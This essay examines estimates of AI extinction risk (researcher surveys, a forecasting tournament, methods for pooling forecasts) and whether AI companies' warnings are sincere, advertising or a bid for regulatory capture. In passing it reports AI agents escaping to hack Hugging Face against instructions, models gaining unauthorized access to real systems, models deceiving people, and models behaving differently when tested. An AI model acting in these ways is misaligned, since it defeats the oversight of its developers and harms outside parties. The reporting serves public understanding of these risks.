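About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not take part. If worried researchers are more likely to answer than calm ones, the results will be too high. An experiment at Harvard suggests how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Small changes to the question and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference.

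Grace has a good reply to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents get $50, and 95% of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced the headline result.

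But this reply creates a different problem, because someone who can't remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines is not a good source of forecasts about them. In a separate survey, Field found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher figures, which is mildly reassuring about the numbers.

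Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected other complaints about the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. One objection was that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task. That is a fair criticism of the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, but the main extinction question doesn't include that assumption, and the two questions had the same median answer in 2023.

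Margaret Mitchell, an ethics scientist at Hugging Face, thought that busy senior people would ignore the invitation and that junior people would be overrepresented. This may be true, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well answer differently. Other critics pointed to funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on AI risk. Grace answers that much of the money went to respondents, to get a broader sample.

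Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions never specify how AI would cause extinction. This matters more than who paid for the survey, because people who give the same number may mean different disasters, as with p(doom). Grace admits that the survey can't separate literal extinction from disempowerment, and that some evidence suggests respondents see extinction as a small part of the total probability. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out that distinction.

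Some people may also type "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In one experiment, college graduates first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their estimate in the form "1 in X". Their estimates for extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question. Grace replies that a researcher who means 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable defense of a 5% median among people who work with numbers, but a weak one for polls of the general public.

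### Superforecasters against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do better than a survey with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general, or superforecasters with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction. They would work in teams, with prize money for accuracy, and talk until they converged.

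*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the forecasts of superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times as high, and the median for specialists in existential risk was 4.75%. Few AI experts took part, so their figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. Superforecasters and experts spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

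The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed even more. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes the study, which paired 11 concerned participants, all experts, with 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably concludes that the disagreement isn't due to missing information or unfamiliarity with the other view. If it were, the exercise would have changed the participants' estimates much more.

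Arithmetic suggests why a gap like this is so hard to close. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so the two groups' odds differed by a factor of about 208. New evidence multiplies a person's odds by how much more likely that evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if AI is dangerous. A skeptic who accepts it should move from 0.12% to 0.36%. It would take about five independent pieces of evidence that strong to bring the skeptic to 20%, but most arguments in a debate are ones the other side has already heard and discounted.

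Cotra (2026) argues in *Science and speculation* that people will never agree on their starting assumptions, and that the scientific process is useful because it can find evidence strong enough to overwhelm those assumptions. Nobody has yet found such evidence about extinction from AI.

### How the forecasters have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes four questions about AI, of which three are on standard tests and one is on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

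| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. People who expect weaker AI will see less danger from it, so this is a reason to trust the 0.38% somewhat less. But a single mistake about the speed of AI would produce all four results, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence against the superforecasters.

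On all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts had nearly identical accuracy. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for instance. As individuals, neither superforecasters nor experts could beat a simple rule that the current trend will continue. More importantly, there was almost no correlation between how accurate someone had been and how much existential risk they saw, so a good record over three years is very weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

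AI researchers haven't been reliable guides to their own field either. In the 2023 survey, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing math problem. Less than three years later, people were already using AI to solve math problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Expert forecasts can also be too far apart to all be good guides. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

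More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also polls a panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters every month, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the spring 2026 round. Asking people questions that resolve within a few years is a much better way to measure their accuracy than asking them for another p(doom).

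### The most recent estimates

No large survey of AI researchers has included the extinction question since December 2024. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the estimates would probably be higher today. That seems likely, but the best evidence is indirect. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2024 survey, only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and just as many chose faster progress. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough.

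Individual advocates have become more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The article treats the idea of a government falling that soon as an outlier and says that even most people in AI safety expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, compared with the 50% in Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

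Part of the new alarm comes from a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that development at Anthropic was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Faster development brings any danger closer, so it should raise estimates for the near future more than estimates for the whole century. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, so it is hard for outsiders to know how much to change their estimates.

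A panel of 272 experts from 37 countries judged 18 of 24 AI risks to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. These estimates are easy to mistake for a p(doom), but the panel defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, severe damage to democracy or privacy, or losses of more than $100 billion. A loss of that size could happen without making extinction more likely. The panel's study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found little agreement about priorities. Even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was among the top three concerns of only 26.8% of the experts.

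### The case against using numbers

Hinton, whose 10–20% estimate is one of the most widely quoted, puts little trust in such figures. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives one is making a wild guess and reporting a "gut feeling", as quoted by Axios. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, and said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

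Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, goes further and calls the risk "completely unquantifiable". Kantrowitz doesn't dismiss the fear, but objects that a percentage makes guesswork about years of future development look like mathematics. This is a good criticism of much of what people said in September 2026, when outsiders mistook a loose 10% for an engineer's calculation.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, argues that the estimates vary so widely that they probably reveal little about the world. One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, Véliz writes that estimates are all over the place "because we are clueless". Véliz also thinks that people's wishes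 influence their predictions, and that frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety.

The two figures that Véliz compares describe different events with deadlines a century apart, so some of the gap between them isn't disagreement. But much real disagreement remains, as the paired study showed. The argument is weaker when it concludes that the estimates are uninformative because they vary. Véliz also says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is itself a judgment about how likely extinction is, even without a percentage.

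Refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to judge the risk. Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every policy on AI already depends on a guess about the future. Suppose a safety measure would be worth adopting only if the risk were above 1%. A minister who calls the risk unquantifiable must still decide whether to adopt the measure, which means judging whether the risk is above 1%. The minister doesn't need to know whether it is 3% or 20%. Stating a rough figure at least lets other people see the guess and argue with it.

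Cotra, who is very worried about AI, has some sympathy for the view that these probabilities are too unreliable to base policy on. Courts and scientists exclude a lot of weak but genuine evidence. Their strict rules help people with different biases to agree, but also delay conclusions. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the UN's climate panel published its first report 94 years later. If the advocates are right about how soon superintelligence will arrive, governments will have to decide whether to act before the evidence meets scientists' usual standard.

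### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose a reader has two estimates, 0.38% from the superforecasters and 10% from the 2024 survey, and no reason to prefer either. The obvious choice is their plain average, (0.38 + 10) / 2 = 5.19%.

The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.38% is odds of 0.0038 / 0.9962 = 0.00381, and 10% is odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying these odds and taking the square root gives 0.0206, which is a probability of 0.0206 / 1.0206, or about 2.0%.

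Both calculations are correct, but they suit different beliefs about the forecasters. The plain average is right if one group has the true figure and the reader can't tell which, because the risk is then equally likely to be 10% or 0.38%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are looking at the same evidence and one estimate is several times too high while the other is too low by a similar factor.

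Extreme answers also affect the methods differently. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the plain average would fall only from 5.19% to 5.00%, because the higher figure largely determines the average when probabilities are small. The geometric mean would be 0.03%, and one absurdly confident person can move it to almost any value.

A reader who gives the superforecasters twice the weight of the researchers would get 3.6% by the first method and 1.2% by the second. A more basic problem is that the superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, while the researchers estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment with no deadline. If only half of the researchers' 10% is extinction, the results with equal weights are 2.7% and 1.4%.

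There is some evidence that pooling forecasts makes them more accurate. In the tournament, the median forecast on short-range questions was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a large improvement. But pooling only cancels errors that differ from person to person, so it couldn't remove the underestimate of AI progress that most participants shared.

### What the spread allows a reader to conclude

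These estimates are too rough to show that 7% is right and 3% is wrong. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI this century between a few tenths of a percent and about 10% is close to the estimate of some respectable group of forecasters. Anyone outside that range needs arguments of their own. An advocate who says 90% can't cite "the experts", since three-quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey put even the broader outcome below 25%. A critic who says one in a million can't cite them either, or the superforecasters.

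Disagreement among forecasters is not evidence that the risk is small. Nobody would call a bridge safe because engineers couldn't agree whether its chance of collapsing was 0.4% or 10%. A forecast can also be low because the forecaster expects people to take the danger seriously. One commenter on Hanania's article wrote that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to restrict or ban the most dangerous systems. If so, their low numbers are not a reason for governments to do nothing.

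The spread in the estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Adopting a plan that makes sense only if the risk is above 30% means trusting the estimates of a minority of researchers over those of the rest and of nearly all superforecasters. There is no need to resolve that disagreement before taking a precaution that would be worthwhile even at 0.3%.

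## Whether warnings from AI companies can be trusted

Companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. When a carmaker announces that its brakes may fail, drivers believe it because the announcement will reduce its sales. A warning from an AI company looks like a more extreme case. Executives and researchers who say their own product could end the human race seem to be speaking against their interests, which would make them unusually credible.

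Unlike a faulty brake, an AI that could outwit humanity would also be the most powerful product anyone had ever sold, so a warning about it might attract investors as well as frighten them. The warning might also lead to regulatory capture, in which governments pass rules that protect established companies from competitors. There are therefore at least three possible explanations for such a warning: the company believes it, wants investment, or wants protection from competitors. Each would lead us to expect different behavior from the company.

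| | If the fear is sincere | If it is advertising | If it is regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives warnings | People with and without money in AI | Mostly people who gain from sales or share prices | Mostly leaders of the biggest companies |
| When they give them | Before there was anything to sell, and more often as AI improves | Around product launches and share sales | When lawmakers are deciding on rules |
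| What they emphasize | Failures, including their own | How powerful the product is | Licenses and tests that small rivals can't afford |
| What they do when warnings become expensive | Keep giving them | Go quiet | Support only rules that cost rivals more |

More than one column can be right, even about the same person. Chief executives, staff researchers and people who have just resigned also have different things to gain, though critics often group them together as "the AI industry". The events of September 2026 involved all three.

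### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarizes his interview with The Wall Street Journal, says he moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added that this was "not a marketing stunt".

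In the rest of the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, Coxon tries to explain why such people carry on. He wrote that many at OpenAI hadn't really taken the risks to heart. Those at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the risks but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon called this an arrogant gamble. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound reasonable in the press but admit to more fear in private.

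Coxon complained that the two companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

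Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios in the same interview, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

The next day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon and gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade. In another post, quoted by The Next Web, he said the company was making a real effort but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A second Anthropic employee also backed Coxon, according to the Associated Press report *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did not immediately comment.

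Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). Axios reported that many people therefore saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

Journalists who cover AI complained instead that the warning lacked specifics. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and found none. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had not revealed any private information about either company, so he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that people had been giving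 the same message in one form or another for years.

Some of this is fair, because "Neither company is acting responsibly" is an accusation, and anyone who makes one should be able to say what the company did. But most of Coxon's argument is about incentives. He thinks companies in a race will eventually take risks that none of them would take alone. Since that is a prediction, there may be no incriminating evidence yet. Forlini also complains that Coxon proposed no remedy, which is not quite right. Coxon's thread suggested that American companies agree on a pace, and that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

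### The case for advertising

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. AI is extremely expensive, its business model is still speculative, and the public dislikes it. The investment pays off only if people let AI into nearly everything they do, which they will do only if they think it is astonishingly good. If AI could wipe out civilization, it can presumably also handle everyday work such as email. Serazio doesn't claim that Coxon was lying, but he thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

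Richard Seymour makes a more political version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the word "criti-hype" from the technology scholar Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour grants that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he is more interested in how the belief helps the companies. He argues that it turns the danger into a reason to build faster, because if AI might kill everyone, conscientious people had better build it before reckless people do.

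Coxon's own account of Anthropic supports him here. It describes staff who think AI may be deadly and conclude that they must win the race to build it. The belief that AI is dangerous is separate from the belief that Anthropic should be the one to build it, and the second is far more convenient for Anthropic. Someone can find Hubinger credible about the danger and still be suspicious when a company says the danger requires it to keep building AI.

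Seymour was less careful on X, where he called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game that had gone on for more than a decade. Leigh Phillips quotes the post in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply in the same magazine, Jacobin. The argument in Seymour's essay is much stronger because it doesn't depend on large numbers of researchers lying for years in support of the same claim.

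Seymour and Phillips also disagree about the July breakout, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to the summary in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Seymour says OpenAI had given the agents tools and loosened their safety restrictions for the test, so they did what OpenAI had set them up to do, and the story of an escape made them look more powerful. Phillips says the agents disobeyed explicit instructions not to go online. Both accounts can be true, but the incident seems unlikely to have been meant as advertising, because OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks afterward and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

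In 2026, AI companies' warnings clustered around share sales, as one would expect if they were advertising. But they also came just after several alarming incidents, so the timing fits sincere fear about equally well. Companies have also called particular models too dangerous to release, from OpenAI's GPT-2 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and such claims bring a kind of publicity that few products get.

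The harm to the companies' own business is harder to reconcile with a marketing plan. Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology that the September warnings encouraged politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. He concludes that "if it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure". Within days, Sam Altman said it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) estimates that the offering would have raised at least $60 billion, but says OpenAI may have been planning the delay anyway.

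A company that keeps telling officials its products are a danger to the world makes it easier for a government to justify ordering them offline. In June, according to The Next Web, the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

### What a prospectus can show

Anthropic repeated its warning in its prospectus, the document where it had the most to lose by being wrong. It told investors in the prospectus, published on 26 October, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged this concern existed "within our organization". The risk section was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

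A company's admission of danger in an IPO filing is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors can sue a company that hides a danger from them, so lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

The details are more informative than the phrase about humanity. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them had reached someone's personal information. It said its models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, which might make it less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. A cautious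 lawyer would have had to include these details, even though an advertiser could have hinted at enormous power without them.

### Motive and effect

A warning can raise a company's value even if the speaker is terrified, or lower it even if the speaker hoped to raise it. Finding out whether warnings help sales would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without them, and the result would be little evidence of what the speaker was thinking.

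Anthropic's IPO is the obvious test of whether the warnings scare investors away, and they clearly didn't. Ten weeks after Hubinger's post, the company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares rose on their first day of trading, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

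It is much less clear whether they attracted any. In August, before Coxon resigned, Anthropic's annualized revenue was already $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. That growth could explain the demand for its shares without the warnings. In September, people expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion. The offering price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. These figures don't show whether fear sold the shares, as a critic could argue, or cost Anthropic half a trillion dollars, as the company could argue, because revenue, the stock market and the news about AI were all changing at once.

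### The case for regulatory capture

David Sacks has made this charge more persistently than anyone. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He made his best version of the argument on 13 September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints most of it.

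Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frighten them. He argued that, as the two leading companies, they can do so without an antitrust exemption, a government approval process or evaluators to police competitors who are well behind. Slowing down voluntarily would earn them goodwill for a later discussion of regulation, he said, and if they didn't, everyone would know that the warnings had been a bid for regulatory capture.

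This challenge is a good one because it concerns conduct that the companies control. But it isn't quite a fair test, because someone who sincerely fears AI may also believe that a company that stops alone will just hand the lead to a less careful rival. Sacks replies that there are only two leaders, but an agreement between two competitors to slow down together would normally raise antitrust concerns. He also expects China to stay out of any global agreement, which gives each company another reason to hesitate.

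A more troubling question is who would write and enforce the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that the evaluator METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) concludes from connections like these that Amodei's allies would end up controlling all AI development in the United States. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, but no industry should choose and pay its own inspectors, or have its executives' friends fill those jobs.

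Amodei answered the general charge in August. According to Kahn, he said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, and others apply only to the most capable models. Regulatory capture usually favors big companies, since they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales.

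The exemptions are a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small start-ups. They are less reassuring to a company about to outgrow them, or to anyone who releases powerful models for others to download. Kahn also points out that rules can favor large companies somewhat and still be worth having. Restaurant chains can comply with food safety law more easily than family restaurants can, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and few people want to abolish the inspections. Proof of regulatory capture would be a reason to oppose particular rules, but it wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

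### The case for sincere fear

Scott Alexander thinks all the corporate explanations for these warnings are clearly false. His best evidence is a 62-page record of a debate about AI risk strategy that Amodei had with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist then, and according to Alexander, Amodei didn't even work in technology, so he had no AI shares to promote or competitors to hold back through regulation.

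By 2017 Amodei was an ordinary employee at OpenAI. He said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, couldn't see how this would help beat competitors and kept returning to how to raise more money. His account suggests that Brockman, though keen to raise money, didn't see warnings of catastrophe as a way to do it.

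This makes it very hard to believe that Amodei invented the fear for Anthropic's benefit. But a long-held belief can become useful later, and Anthropic may still consider its business when deciding how to word its warnings and when to issue them.

Alexander's other main argument is that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. He says the AI Impacts survey went mostly to academics without company affiliations. About half the respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists most often credited with deep learning, began warning publicly about AI in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, even though he runs an AI company worth $3 billion and would stand to gain from issuing warnings if they were good for business.

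"Just as worried" is slightly too strong. The survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment, while Hubinger's estimate was for everyone dying within a decade. Hinton also isn't a clear example of an outsider, because he worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely. Many of these people have read the same books and had the same arguments, so their agreement is partly due to shared influence. Ball thinks the industry has spent years setting the terms of the debate, which would affect academics too. Still, if the warnings were advertising, fear should be rare among people who don't profit from it, and it is common among them.

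### What the companies and their employees have done

Companies can issue warnings without giving anything up, so the most useful evidence of their sincerity comes from decisions that require a sacrifice. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

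The episode is good evidence that OpenAI acts on some alignment failures, but only slight evidence that its leaders fear extinction. Giving up a flagship release during a race is expensive, and a company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have released the model with a dramatic warning. But Sacks had already offered a more self-interested explanation for such decisions. Customers don't want an agent that lies to them or gets into other people's computers, and OpenAI could face enormous lawsuits if its agent did so. OpenAI also released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the gap was only a matter of weeks.

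Anthropic's record is mixed as well. In February it abandoned a binding commitment in its responsible scaling policy that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. At the end of November Amodei said, in a post that Hot Air reproduces, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which is roughly what Sacks had dared him to do. That delay was voluntary, so Anthropic remains free to decide case by case.

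Employees have less power than executives, but their behavior is informative. On 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 people who worked at AI companies signed an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is fairly safe, so each signature is weak evidence. Still, many people in the industry shared Coxon's worry, and they were asking for something that could slow their own employers' growth.

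The dispute at OpenAI in October is harder to interpret. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. The three researchers also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

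Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share. A company can have legitimate secrets, but it can also use confidentiality as a pretext to get rid of critics. Neither account gives much support to the idea that the companies' warnings are advertising. The firings have no bearing on that idea if OpenAI is right, and if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping outsiders look for danger, which would make little sense if news of danger sold the product. The researchers' account, if true, would still be a serious reason to distrust OpenAI's claims that its models are safe.

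### Five checks on a warning

A reader can't investigate every employee who resigns from an AI company, but five things are worth checking. The first is whether the speaker sincerely believes the warning, and the last is whether other evidence supports it.

One way to judge whether a warning is sincere is to look for a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for someone who did not mean what they said. Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving when he did. His shares would have started to vest in early November, about two weeks before the company went public, so someone who wanted both money and attention would have waited. Daniel Kokotajlo sent a similar signal in 2024, when he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI even though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

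A reader can roughly estimate how much Coxon's resignation should raise their confidence that he is sincere. Suppose they start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 20 in 1,000 researchers in his position who truly feared extinction would resign publicly and give up their shares, compared with 4 in 1,000 who didn't fear it. The resignation is then five times as likely if he is sincere, so the odds become 5 to 1 and the reader's confidence should rise to 83%. For a reader who started at 10%, it should rise only to 36%.

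These numbers are invented, and the most important is the 4 insincere researchers who would resign. Kantrowitz notes that speaking out against AI companies can be a good career, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. Hype might also raise the value of Coxon's OpenAI shares. If 10 of the 1,000 insincere researchers would have resigned for such reasons, the resignation is only twice as likely from a sincere person, and a reader who started out 50% confident that Coxon was sincere should end at 67%. Tenbarge emphasizes how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic, but that is why he lost his shares there.

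The next thing to check is consistency over time. Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic for safety reasons fits what he said when he left. His three years of pretraining research fit it less well, because that work makes models more capable. He may have changed his mind, though. He told Axios that he finally quit because of the pressure to win, combined with models becoming harder to monitor. Amodei's public statements have been consistent for much longer, but he runs a company that builds the technology, so his conduct deserves more weight than his statements.

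None of this shows that the danger is real. Sincere people can still be wrong, and because many people sincerely disagree about AI, some of them must be. People also knew before September that many researchers were afraid, so learning that one more is sincere should barely change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

Specificity matters because a precise claim can turn out to be wrong, so the speaker takes a risk in making it and listeners can learn something from it. Coxon was fairly vague. He described no particular incident of misconduct and gave no probability with his "could kill us all" warning. His most checkable statement, made in the Wall Street Journal interview, was still hedged with a "could". He said that AI was on course for some of the more aggressive scenarios, in which things could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

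Expertise should be judged claim by claim. Ball complains that everyone assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they make the technology, and he calls Coxon a junior researcher. Even a junior researcher is a good witness to what his colleagues say at work, how fast models are improving, and whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Coxon told Axios that this last problem was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But pretraining research gives him no special knowledge of how an AI would take over a country or kill eight billion people.

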